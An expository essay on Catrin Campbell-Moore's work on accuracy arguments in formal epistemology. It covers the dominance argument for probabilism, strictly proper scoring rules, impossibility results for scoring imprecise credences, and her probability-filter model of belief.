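# Catrin Campbell-Moore on accuracy and imprecise credences

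## Accuracy arguments and what an imprecise credence is

Catrin Campbell-Moore is a Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at the University of Bristol who works on logic and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. The University of Bristol's *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore* lists a 2019–2022 Leverhulme fellowship on undermining beliefs and imprecise probabilities. Much of her work bears on whether the aim of getting close to the truth can justify rules for degrees of belief, even when those degrees are too imprecise to express as a single number.

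A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas has credence 0.7 that she did. Most philosophers who work with credences accept probabilism, the rule that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so her credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1. An older defence of the rule is that someone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. An accuracy argument instead tries to show that credences that break the rule are further from the truth than they need to be, whatever the truth is.

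### Credal sets and the case for them

In the standard model, a believer's credences are precise, meaning that a single probability function assigns one number to each proposition on which she has a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates how demanding this is with the question of whether the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence, it is hard to see what could be wrong with 0.75001.

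An imprecise credence is a belief state that no single probability function captures. The usual model is a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. The set can be pictured as a committee, where each function gives one member's opinion and the believer holds whatever all the members agree on. If the members' values for rain run from 0.3 to 0.6, the believer thinks rain is less likely than an event with a 0.7 chance, but has no settled view on whether rain is more likely than not. When new evidence arrives, each member updates on it separately.

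The main motive for imprecise credences is that evidence can be too thin or too conflicted to single out one number. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and know nothing about the bias of another. The precise model will typically give heads 0.5 in both cases, although you have a great deal of evidence for the first 0.5 and none for the second. A credal set can represent the difference, with the single value 0.5 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other. When two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the evidence is plentiful but conflicting. In an odder example from Adam Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object is more toothpaste.

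Defenders of precise credences have a decent reply to the coin example, which is that the two credences of 0.5 respond differently to new evidence. Someone who starts with a uniform spread over the possible biases moves from 0.5 to about 0.67 after seeing one head, while someone who has already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses moves to about 0.505 after seeing another head. So the precise model does represent the difference between the two cases, through how much new evidence changes each credence. The reply does not explain why a reasonable person might prefer to bet on the fair coin.

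Daniel Ellsberg's urn illustrates that preference. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Anyone who maximises expected winnings with one probability function cannot have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set can easily represent the uncertainty about the urn. Every member gives red 1/3, and the members differ over how to divide the other 2/3 between blue and yellow. Separate intervals for blue and yellow would omit the fact that the two probabilities always sum to 2/3. Representing the uncertainty this way does not settle whether the preferences are rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute them to a rule of thumb, useful in ordinary life, of suspecting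 anyone who offers you a bet.

### The dominance argument

The case for imprecision, then, is based on evidence and choice. An accuracy argument also needs an accuracy measure, or scoring rule, which measures how close a belief state is to the truth in each possible world. Scoring rules are usually penalties. The best known is the Brier score, or squared-error score, which gives a credence of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. The penalty for a whole belief state is the sum of the penalties for its propositions.

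Suppose someone has credence 0.8 in rain and also 0.8 in no rain. If it rains, her squared error is 0.04 for the first credence and 0.64 for the second, a total of 0.68. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the total is the same. With credence 0.5 in each proposition, her total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The second pair of credences accuracy-dominates the first, meaning that it is more accurate in every possible world, and she can work this out without knowing whether it will rain.

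The example generalizes to any pair of credences that violates the laws of probability. We can draw the two credences as a point in a square, with the possible truths at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pairs that obey the laws of probability form the straight line between those corners. If a point is off the line, the foot of the perpendicular from it to the line is, by Pythagoras, closer than the original point to everything on the line, including both corners. If the credences sum to 1 + e, moving to the foot reduces the squared distance to each corner by e²/2. Here e is 0.6, so the reduction is 0.18.

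Bruno de Finetti proved a result of this kind using the Brier score as a forecaster's penalty, and Roger Rosencrantz reinterpreted it as a measure of inaccuracy, as *The Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism without the Additivity assumption* (2020) recounts. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to a large family of measures that are continuous, strictly proper (a condition that needs its own section) and additive. A measure is additive if the penalty for a belief state is the sum of the penalties for its separate credences. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, argued that the result holds without additivity. Michael Nielsen found a flaw in Pettigrew's proof and supplied a correct one.

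The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the current theorem in two parts. First, if a credence function breaks the laws of probability, some probability function is more accurate in every world. Second, if a credence function obeys those laws, no other credence function, probabilistic or not, is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some. Without the second part, the argument might count against every credence function.

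### Strict propriety

An accuracy measure is strictly proper if anyone whose credences form a probability function expects those credences, and no others, to be the most accurate. The Brier score passes. Someone with credence p in rain expects a credence of x to cost

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is zero only at x = p. With p = 0.7, she expects her own credence to have an inaccuracy of 0.21 and full certainty of rain to have an inaccuracy of 0.30.

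Squaring the distance avoids two problems that arise when the penalty for credence x is the plain distance from the truth, 1 − x for a true proposition and x for a false one. First, a person with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for her own credence and only 0.30 for certainty, so by her own estimate she should switch to certainty. Pettigrew works through this absolute-value score as a standard example of a measure that is not strictly proper. Second, the dominance argument fails under this score. *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of three propositions of which exactly one is true. A credence of 1/3 in each receives a total penalty of 4/3 in every world, whereas a credence of zero in all three, which is incoherent, receives only 1. The Brier score gives the coherent credences the lower penalty,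 2/3 against 1.

Much therefore depends on strict propriety, and two of Campbell-Moore's papers are about it. One describes the measures that have it, and the other, written with Benjamin Levinstein, discusses why anyone should insist on it.

### What strictly proper measures look like

Campbell-Moore (2024), in *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results*, begins with exposition. She gives an accessible proof, under some simplifying assumptions, of a theorem that the statistician Mark Schervish published in 1989. Let v be the truth value of a proposition (1 if true, 0 if false) and x someone's credence in it. Setting aside a baseline for perfect accuracy, the strictly proper measures are those whose penalty has the form

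s(v, x) = ∫ᵥˣ (t − v) λ(dt),

where the integral runs from v to x and λ is a weighting that puts some positive weight on every interval between 0 and 1.

The formula can be read in terms of bets. Let t be the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Someone with credence x in rain buys every ticket costing less than x. If it stays dry, she loses t on each of them, and the integral from 0 to x adds up those losses. If it rains, she misses a profit of 1 − t on each ticket costing more than x. The weighting λ sets how much the tickets at each price count. Levinstein has built on Schervish's result to defend a reading of this sort, on which the accuracy of a credence is a kind of average of how well it serves you across the decisions you might face.

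Setting λ(dt) = 2dt gives all prices the same weight, and the integral becomes (x − v)², the Brier score. The score for a credence of 0.8 in a falsehood is the integral of 2t from 0 to 0.8, or 0.64, as before. Other weightings give other measures. For instance, putting more weight near 0 and 1 penalizes misplaced near-certainty more heavily. All these measures are strictly proper because someone with credence p expects to lose ∫ₓᵖ (p − t) λ(dt) by switching to x. This loss is positive whenever x and p differ, since λ gives every interval positive weight.

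Campbell-Moore then connects this with a second description, common in statistics, that uses Bregman divergences. Let φ(x) be the accuracy that someone with credence x expects her own credence to have. For a strictly proper measure the graph of φ is convex, curving upwards like a bowl. The penalty is the height of the curve at v above the tangent line drawn at x:

s(v, x) = φ(v) − φ(x) − (v − x)φ′(x).

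For the Brier score, φ(x) is −x(1 − x), and the right-hand side again equals (x − v)². Where λ has a density, that density is φ″, the curvature of the bowl, which connects the two descriptions. For the Brier score, φ″ is 2 everywhere.

The new theorem concerns estimates of quantities other than truth values. Campbell-Moore's example is next week's rainfall in millimetres, where someone estimates 10 and the true figure turns out to be 30. A measure is strictly proper for such a quantity if everyone expects to do best by reporting her own expected value for it and no other value. Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 2014 that the integral form, with v now free to be any possible value of the quantity, guarantees strict propriety. Campbell-Moore proves the converse, that every strictly proper measure for estimates has this form, provided its penalties are absolutely continuous,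 a smoothness condition that allows one to recover them from their slopes.

The hard part is to show that the same weighting works for every possible true value. For any one true value k, the slope of the penalty determines a weighting, mₖ(t) = s′(k, t)/(t − k), but so far this weighting could change with k. So Campbell-Moore takes two possible values, k and r, and considers a person who is sure that the quantity is one or the other, and whose probabilities give it an expected value of t. By propriety, her expected penalty is lowest at t, so its slope there is zero. Writing out that equation and rearranging it gives mₖ(t) = mᵣ(t). For squared error, the weighting is again 2 throughout, and the estimate of 10 has a penalty of 400 when the true value is 30.

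Campbell-Moore notes that the theorem covers only one quantity at a time. It also applies only to estimates between the lowest and highest possible values, because strict propriety doesn't constrain the penalties outside that range. She conjectures that it would still hold without absolute continuity, which Schervish did not need for credences. The Bregman form is also harder to derive than before. Someone who is certain that a quantity equals 0.5 and someone who gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each have the same expected value, but under squared error the first expects a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 0.25. Expected accuracy therefore no longer gives a single function φ, and Campbell-Moore has to derive the Bregman form from the integral.

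The result was in use before she posted the paper in December 2024. Kevin Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues relied on the characterisation for estimates in *Deference Done Better* (2021), a paper on when to defer to someone else's opinions.

### Getting strict propriety from weaker conditions

We still need a reason to think that an accuracy measure should be strictly proper, and James Joyce offers a well-known one. He holds that for any probability function, some body of evidence makes it the only rational one to have. For example, you might learn that it gives the objective chances, and learn nothing else. But if you could have that function and expect some other credences to be just as accurate, you would be free to switch to them, so the function would not be the only rational response. Alan Hájek objects to the first step because some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves,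 may not have chances.

Campbell-Moore and Levinstein (2021), in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, see a different gap. They think the main argument for strict propriety supports only weak propriety, on which a person with probabilistic credences should never expect other credences to be more accurate than her own, though she may expect them to be equally accurate. They keep this argument and add two conditions, strict truth-directedness and additivity. Strict truth-directedness requires that moving a credence closer to the truth always makes it more accurate. They call this non-negotiable, and it is hard to imagine a measure of accuracy without it. They describe additivity as common and plausible. Together with weak propriety, these conditions entail strict propriety, so it needs no separate argument.

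The integral form makes the result easy to see for a single proposition. A measure that is only weakly proper can have a gap in its weighting. Suppose λ puts no weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Then credences of 0.45 and 0.55 in rain incur the same penalty as each other, whether or not it rains, so a person with the first expects the second to do equally well. But if it rains, 0.55 is closer to the truth and should incur a smaller penalty. Strict truth-directedness rules out such gaps and therefore such ties. Additivity then extends the result from single credences to whole belief states, because an additive measure is strictly proper exactly when each of its parts is.

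How much this achieves depends on additivity, as Alexander Pruss showed with a counterexample in *Truth-directedness and propriety of scoring rules does not imply strict propriety* (2022). He takes someone's credences in a proposition and its negation, finds the nearest pair that sums to 1, and gives the original pair that nearest pair's Brier score. The resulting measure is weakly proper, strictly truth-directed, bounded and smooth. Yet the person with 0.8 in rain and 0.8 in no rain gets the same score as the person with 0.5 in each, so the dominance argument no longer applies to her. Pruss does not find additivity very plausible, and concludes that the result does little to support probabilism.

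That seems a little harsh, though he is right to focus on additivity. Pettigrew once defended additivity by arguing that a person's credences are a "motley agglomeration" of separate states, so we may as well add up their scores. He later came to doubt this, because some features that bear on accuracy might belong to the credences taken together. One could be giving equal credence to two propositions that are either both true or both false, although the Brier score already rewards that and is additive. Levinstein himself has raised another worry, that how much a proposition matters can depend on which world is actual, and additive measures cannot reflect this. A defender of probabilism can use the stronger dominance theorem and do without additivity, or she can accept additivity and get strict propriety with only weak further assumptions. Pruss's example shows that she cannot do without additivity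 and still get strict propriety from just weak propriety and truth-directedness.

Both of Campbell-Moore's papers concern precise credences. The x in the integral is a single number, and truth-directedness compares one number with another. A credal set whose probabilities for rain range from 0.3 to 0.6 gives no single value for x, and attempts to score the whole set with a single number have their own difficulties.

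## Why numerical scores do not favour imprecise credences

If forecasts may be imprecise, no continuous score that gives each forecast a single real number is strictly proper. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane announced this result at a conference in 2011, in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, and published the full version in 2012. Their forecaster states a lower and an upper probability for an event. A score is strictly proper if every forecaster, whether or not her two probabilities coincide, regards her own forecast as better than any other. It is continuous if a small change in either probability makes only a small change in the penalty. They also assume that a forecaster whose two probabilities coincide maximises her expected score in the usual way.

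### The penalty curve

A single proposition is enough to show the obstacle. A credence of x in rain has a Brier penalty of x² if it stays dry and (1 − x)² if it rains, so we can plot it as the point (x², (1 − x)²). As x goes from 0 to 1, the point traces a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bends towards (0, 0), where both penalties are zero. Credence 0.5 is in the middle, at (0.25, 0.25).

The interval from 0 to 1 represents someone with no idea whether it will rain, so suppose its penalty is the same in both worlds. Credence 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 in both. If the interval's penalty is 0.30, credence 0.5 dominates it, and anyone with the interval has a reason to abandon it. If the penalty is 0.20, the interval dominates credence 0.5, and a person with credence 0.5 expects a lower penalty from the interval than from her own credence. If the penalty is exactly 0.25, the two states tie and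 nobody has a reason to switch, but strict propriety requires each person to expect to do worse by switching.

The two penalties need not be equal. Suppose an imprecise state has penalty a if it stays dry and b if it rains, both between 0 and 1. If √a + √b = 1, the state lies on the curve and ties with credence √a. If the sum is greater than 1, every credence between 1 − √b and √a dominates the state. If the sum is less than 1, the state dominates every credence between √a and 1 − √b. For example, if the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 had penalties of 0.25 and 0.36, credence 0.45 would dominate it, with penalties of about 0.20 and 0.30.

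Two natural ways of scoring a set give penalties that lie off the curve, on opposite sides. Jennifer Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, considers the idea that a set is as close to the truth as its nearest member, just as a café's distance from Central Park is measured to the nearest part of the park. On this measure, the interval from 0 to 1 has no penalty in either world, so a person who cares about accuracy should have no opinion about anything contingent. If we instead average the penalties of the nearest and farthest members, the interval gets a penalty of 0.5, and precise credences always do better.

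### Why other scores do no better

The curve is specific to the Brier score, but the general proof does not use it, so a different score would not avoid the trouble. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give a version of the proof based on strict immodesty, their counterpart of strict propriety. A person is strictly immodest if she regards her own belief state, and no other, as rational on grounds of accuracy. They also assume that if she regards a state as rational, she must also regard as rational any state that is at least as accurate in every world.

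Suppose two different belief states had the same penalty if it rains. One of them does at least as well as the other if it stays dry, and therefore in both worlds. A person in the other state would have to count the first as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two belief states can have the same penalty for rain.

But this is impossible. An interval's two ends can vary separately, so the intervals fill a triangle in the plane, and the score would have to give every point of the triangle a different number, continuously. These numbers would form a stretch of the number line. Removing three points from inside the triangle leaves it in one piece, but removing any three points from the stretch breaks it up, because at most two of them can be its ends. A continuous function cannot turn one piece into several, so no such score exists.

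Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that small repairs do not help. Their proof allows infinite penalties and does not assume that anyone maximises expected utility. Giving up continuity does not help much either, because a strictly immodest score would have to jump somewhere in every region of the triangle, however small. An occasional jump might be defensible, say where an interval shrinks to a single number, but not jumps throughout the triangle. They credit Campbell-Moore with pointing out that the result extends to any finite number of propositions. The three-point argument no longer works in that case, so the proof needs the deeper theorem that no continuous one-to-one function maps an open region into a space of fewer dimensions.

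### Schoenfield's argument

Schoenfield (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* without assuming propriety of any kind, and the curve illustrates her argument. In her main example, all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce holds that a credence of 0.5 would be irrational here, because you would be acting as if you had some reason to rule out the other chances. He thinks your credal set should include every value in the range.

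Schoenfield measures accuracy from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Under her Permission principle, you cannot be required to have a belief state if, on every acceptable accuracy measure, some other state is at least as accurate in every world, since accuracy would then give no reason to insist on it. Under her Extension premise, a measure for imprecise states must agree, on the precise ones, with a plausible and continuous measure for precise credences. Boundedness keeps all scores between 0 and 1, with certainty in the truth scoring 1 and certainty in the falsehood scoring 0. Campbell-Moore pointed out to her that a weaker premise would be enough, namely that for every imprecise state some precise state is more accurate and some other precise state is less accurate.

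The last premise, Probabilistic Admissibility, is that nothing dominates a credal set whose members are all probability functions. The argument relies most on this premise, and Joyce would find it hard to reject. He thinks that, for any such set, some body of evidence would require you to adopt it, and he would not want evidence to require a needlessly inaccurate state.

Any credal set for heads and tails has some accuracy r if the coin lands heads. Since the accuracy of precise credences varies continuously from worst to best, some precise credence also has accuracy r if the coin lands heads. If one of the two were more accurate when the coin lands tails, it would dominate the other, contrary to Probabilistic Admissibility. So they are equally accurate in both worlds, and by Permission nothing can require the credal set. On the plot, the credal set must therefore lie on the curve.

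One could reply that a single number is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of an imprecise state. Joyce holds this view, and so do Seidenfeld and colleagues where the aim is to elicit forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler warn that giving up numerical measures in general would undermine the existing accuracy arguments for probabilism. Schoenfield has a second argument that applies even if accuracy is a set of numbers or something else. She replaces Extension and Boundedness with the assumption that accuracy depends only on how confident you are in each proposition and whether it is true. Someone whose credence in heads is the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 has the same interval for tails, so she is equally accurate however the coin lands, as is someone with credence 0.5 in each. If either were more accurate than the other in one world, she would be more accurate in both, which Probabilistic Admissibility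 forbids. The two states are therefore either equally accurate or incomparable, so there is still no accuracy-based case for requiring the interval.

A defender of imprecision might claim that thin evidence merely permits an imprecise credence. This conflicts with the Principal Principle, the rule that your credence should match the chance when you know it. Since the imprecise credence and credence 0.5 are always equally accurate, Permission applies in both directions, so nothing can require credence 0.5, even if you know that the coin is fair. Defenders of precise credences avoid this problem because they can reject Probabilistic Admissibility for imprecise states and give the interval from 0 to 1 a penalty of 0.30. Someone who thinks that every credal set is permissible on some evidence cannot do that. Schoenfield does not conclude that everyone should have a precise credence in everything,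 because it may sometimes be indeterminate what attitude a person has or ought to have.

### Living with ties

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep numerical scores and accept the ties. They replace strict immodesty with mild immodesty, on which a rational person always regards her own belief state as rational but may also regard other states as rational. Joyce defends the strict form by arguing that a person whose credences recommend different credences undermines herself. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that this shows only that she should not regard another state as better than her own, since she can regard one as equally good without undermining herself.

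Mild immodesty is a weak condition, satisfied even by a measure that gives every belief state a penalty of 7, so they add three more. If every value in one set is closer to the truth than every value in another, the first set must be more accurate. Adding values further from the truth than all the existing ones must not improve a set, and adding closer values must not make it worse. They prove that every imprecise state has the same penalties as one precise credence between its lower and upper ends. For example, scoring a set by its midpoint satisfies the conditions and makes the interval from 0 to 1 exactly as accurate as credence 0.5.

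They do not regard this as a drawback. In their view, imprecise credences reflect the quality of the evidence, and people with very different evidence can be equally accurate. A historian who knows that Chester Arthur wore mutton chops is no more accurate on that point than someone who believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler wrote several years before *Strict Propriety is Weak*, and so do not consider whether its result threatens their proposal. It might seem to, because Campbell-Moore and Levinstein get from the weaker condition to the stronger one with the help of truth-directedness, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept. (Additivity makes no difference when there is only one proposition.)

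Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler complain that strict immodesty makes Jules, who has credence 0.9 in rain, regard Jim's 0.901 as irrational. But for precise credences, any weakly proper and truth-directed measure already requires Jules to expect Jim's credence to be less accurate than his own, though only by a millionth under the Brier score. Precise and imprecise states can still tie, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's truth-directedness condition does not compare credence 0.5 with the interval from 0 to 1, which contains it. A stronger condition that ruled out such ties would contradict their other axioms, which make the ties unavoidable.

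If the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly as accurate as credence 0.5, a person who cares only about accuracy may move from one to the other and back without any new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield illustrate this worry in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily* with the example of Delia. Her evidence supports a credence of 0.1 in intelligent life on other planets, but she thinks it would be fun to believe in it. She adopts the interval from 0 to 1 because it is no less accurate than her current credence, and then moves to 0.9 for the same reason.

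With numerical scores, each imprecise state for a single proposition ties with only one precise credence, so Delia could move from 0.1 to some imprecise state and back, but not on to 0.9. She can reach 0.9 if the accuracy of a set is the set of its members' scores, and one state counts as less accurate than another only when every member of the first scores below every member of the second. The interval is then no worse than 0.1, and 0.9 is no worse than the interval, although 0.9 may well be worse than 0.1.

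Builes and colleagues respond by giving up scores and instead judging a belief state by the guesses it permits when a person has to choose between propositions. With credence 0.1, Delia should guess that there is no intelligent life elsewhere, while with the interval she may guess either way. Moving to the interval would therefore permit a guess she now considers worse, so she has a reason to keep her precise credence. A person who already has the interval has no similar reason against settling on a precise credence. Builes and colleagues accept that someone with no idea about aliens may become 90% sure they exist for no reason.

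### Several possibilities at once

Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, show that some imprecise states do worse than tie with precise ones. They begin by closing a gap in Schoenfield's first argument, which covers only two possibilities. If you also have opinions about whether the coin is fair, there are four possibilities, and two states that tie in one of them may differ in the other three. Berger and Das score each proposition separately, under conditions much like Schoenfield's, and assume that two states with equal scores for every proposition have equal scores overall. It follows that every imprecise state ties with some assignment of precise credences, however many possibilities there are.

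But these precise credences may break the laws of probability. Suppose you know nothing about the biases of a four-sided die and a five-sided die, so you have the interval from 0 to 1 for each face of each die. If a precise credence r is as accurate as that interval for one face, it is as accurate for every face. The matching credences sum to 4r for one die and 5r for the other, and these cannot both equal 1. So for at least one die, your imprecise state is only as accurate as an incoherent set of credences, and by the dominance argument for probabilism, some probability function is more accurate than both however the die lands.

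Under midpoint scoring, for example, r is 0.5, so your penalty for the four-sided die is 4 × 0.25 = 1, whichever face comes up. Someone with credence 0.25 in each face has a penalty of 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75.

This undermines both Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's position and the claim that thin evidence always permits the matching credal set. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler wanted accuracy to be neutral between precise and imprecise states, so that the quality of the evidence could decide between them, but accuracy is not neutral for at least one of the dice.

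Berger and Das assume that overall accuracy depends only on the scores for separate propositions. This is the assumption to question, and they raise a problem for it themselves. Suppose a credal set contains all the probability functions that give heads a value between 0.2 and 0.8, and we add an incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both heads and tails. The interval for each proposition stays the same, so on their assumption the accuracy does too, and no dominance argument can rule out the incoherent function. They suggest excluding it by requiring that each member of a credal set be a credence function you could rationally have on some evidence.

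Ellsberg's urn suggests a further reason for doubt, since any score computed from separate intervals for blue and yellow ignores the link between the two probabilities. This seems to be the best objection to the argument about the dice, but it doesn't answer Schoenfield's argument about the coin.

### Changing the decision rule

Carr accepts that no single measure of a credal set's inaccuracy will justify a requirement to have imprecise credences. But a credal set has both a lower inaccuracy, that of its best member, and an upper inaccuracy, that of its worst, just as a flat can be near one end of a large campus and far from the other. Which distance matters depends on what you want. Carr measures both inaccuracies from the chances rather than from the truth. Under her proposed rule, we first discard any state if another state's lower inaccuracy is never greater and sometimes smaller. We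 then apply the same test to the remaining states, using upper inaccuracy.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and you have no idea which. A set that contains all three values has a lower inaccuracy of zero whatever the chance is. Any set that leaves one out, such as the precise credence 0.5, fails the first stage. The second stage removes sets that are too wide. If the chance is 0.2 and we use squared distance, the least accurate member of a set running from 0.2 to 0.8 has an inaccuracy of 0.36, while the least accurate member of the interval from 0 to 1 has an inaccuracy of 0.64. The surviving sets run from the lowest possible chance to the highest, as defenders of imprecise credences wanted.

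With the stages reversed, credence 0.5 comes out best. So the verdict depends on the decision rule as much as on the measure of accuracy, and it is hard to see what could justify either order except the result it gives. Carr, who doubts that rationality ever requires imprecise credences, concedes that some stipulation is inevitable. The rule can also give no weight to good evidence. If a witness who is 90% reliable tells you that the coin landed heads, you still cannot rule out tails, and your lower credence in heads stays at zero. Carr replies that this is a problem for anyone who thinks credences should cover all the chances that the evidence leaves open.

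### Changing what the score is for

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, obtain strictly proper scores for credal sets, but they have to change the usual set-up, which they first show fails. In their version of the usual set-up, every member of a forecaster's credal set must expect the honest report to do at least as well as any other. If the credal set is the interval from 0 to 1, a member who is certain of rain expects no penalty for a credence of 1, so the interval must have no penalty if it rains. By the same reasoning, it must have none if it doesn't rain, so the interval dominates credence 0.5. They prove that a score meets even the non-strict form of the condition on honest reports only if it gives every report the same value.

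Their alternative adds a decision-maker who acts on the forecast and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. To act on a credal set, she has to combine its members, for instance by weighting them. Suppose the forecaster's set for rain runs from 0.6 to 0.8, and she announces that she will weight the two ends equally. She will then act on 0.7, so the forecaster can do just as well by reporting 0.7 as by reporting the whole set. To prevent this, she announces only how likely she is to use each weighting, and draws one at random after receiving the report. The full set lets her take the right action under whichever weighting she draws, while a report of 0.7 will usually lead her to the wrong one. The forecaster then does best only by reporting honestly, as long as every weighting has a chance of being drawn and the decision-maker has a unique best action for each probability function.

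Under this scheme, however, the score no longer measures how close a belief state is to the truth. It depends on the decision-maker's interests and a random draw, as well as on the forecast and the weather. The forecaster also has to use the decision-maker's weights to evaluate her own prospects, so for any given draw she reasons as if she had a precise credence. The scheme gives someone who already has an imprecise credence a reason to report it honestly, but not a reason to have one.

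Singh and colleagues' approach also cannot distinguish all credal sets, since it treats a set as equivalent to the one we get by adding every mixture of its members. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin from a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters. A forecaster who knows this might want to report just those two values, but the approach treats that report as the same as reporting the whole interval between them.

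## Campbell-Moore's models of belief beyond a set of probabilities

We have to choose a model of belief before we can measure the accuracy of beliefs, because the model determines what we score. Singh and colleagues, for instance, treat a credal set with only two values as the same state as the whole interval between them. Campbell-Moore has worked on richer models that distinguish such states.

Campbell-Moore starts from a proposal by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose someone is 90% sure that she will get through airport security in half an hour. Moss thinks that she has a simple attitude, belief, to a complex content, the set of all probability functions that give that proposition 0.9. On the usual view, she has a complex attitude, 0.9 confidence, to the simple proposition itself. Moss calls such a set of functions a probabilistic content. For example, "Rain is likelier than not" is the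 set of functions that give rain more than 0.5. A person's whole belief state is the collection of all the contents she believes, so it is a set of sets of probability functions.

Moss has a simple explanation of what is wrong with having credence 0.8 in rain and 0.8 in no rain. No probability function gives both values, so the two contents have no member in common and the beliefs are inconsistent. In *Believing Probabilistic Contents*, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2019) give a different reason to be interested in Moss's model. They argue that it can represent every opinion that the other current models of imprecise belief can, and some that they can't.

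### What simpler models leave out

The simplest of those models gives each proposition a lower and an upper probability. Suppose a football fan thinks her team is at least as likely to win as to draw, at least as likely to draw as to lose, and no more likely to win than not. Her opinions put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a defeat between 0 and 1/3. But these bounds don't capture her opinion that a win is at least as likely as a draw, because they also allow a probability function that gives a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a defeat 1/6.

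A credal set preserves her comparisons, but standard credal sets are closed and convex, meaning they include all limits and mixtures of their members. A closed set that contains every value for rain above 0.5 must also contain 0.5, so the same set represents both "rain is likelier than not" and "rain is at least as likely as not".

A set of desirable gambles, which contains the gambles a person strictly prefers to nothing, can distinguish thinking rain strictly more likely than snow from thinking it only at least as likely. In the first case, the set includes the gamble that wins £1 if it rains and loses £1 if it snows. In the second, it includes that gamble with any amount of money added, however small, but need not include the gamble itself. A coherent set leaves out the gamble that always pays nothing and includes any gamble that cannot lose and might win. It also includes all sums and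 positive multiples of its members.

These lists also fail to distinguish some different states of belief. Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but have no idea which. One gamble pays £1 on heads and loses £10 on tails, and another does the reverse. The first is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 10/11, and the second only if the probability of tails is. You cannot tell which gamble is good, so neither is on your list, which contains only gambles that win on both heads and tails. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has the same list. But you know that one of the two gambles is good, and she doesn't, because for all she knows the coin is fair, in which case each gamble has an expected loss of £4.50.

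Specialists in imprecise probability therefore moved to sets of desirable gamble sets, which list the sets of gambles that contain at least one desirable gamble. Your list includes the pair, but hers does not. In Moss's terms, you believe the content "the probability of heads is either 0 or 1", which is not convex.

### A dart that might hit a line

In the other relevant example, a dart is equally likely to land on any point of a board. The line between two of the board's rings has no area, so you believe that the probability of hitting it is below 0.01, below 0.0001, and below every other positive number. But the dart could hit the line, so you also believe that the probability is above 0. Any finite set of these beliefs is consistent. For example, if the smallest upper bound in the set is one in a billion, a probability of one in two billion satisfies every belief in it. But no probability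 function satisfies all the beliefs together, because no real number is above 0 and below every positive number.

A credal set should contain the probability functions that fit everything you believe. No function does so here, so the set is empty, as it would be for someone who contradicts herself outright. A set of desirable gambles can represent these beliefs. You would accept a free ticket that pays £1 if the dart hits the line, but you would not pay anything for it and would sell it at any positive price. Van Camp and Seidenfeld (2022), in *Exposing some points of interest about non-exposed points of desirability*, discuss sets of desirable gambles that, like this one, no set of probability functions can represent.

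Campbell-Moore and Konek do not think such a person is obviously irrational. They note that Moss could restore consistency by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Campbell-Moore's later model keeps ordinary probabilities and relaxes the requirement that all the beliefs fit together at once.

### Probability filters

Campbell-Moore introduced the model in *Probability Filters as a Model of Belief* (2021). A probability filter is a collection of probabilistic contents that is closed under supersets and finite intersections. Closure under supersets means that if you believe rain is at least 70% likely, you also believe it is at least 60% likely. Closure under finite intersections means that if you believe two contents, you also believe their conjunction. A coherent filter excludes the empty set, which no probability function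 satisfies.

Every credal set corresponds to a filter, the collection of all contents that include the whole set. The beliefs about the dart generate a filter that corresponds to no credal set. This filter contains "above 0", "below ε" for every positive ε, and whatever follows from finitely many of these. It does not contain the empty set, which would follow only from infinitely many of them.

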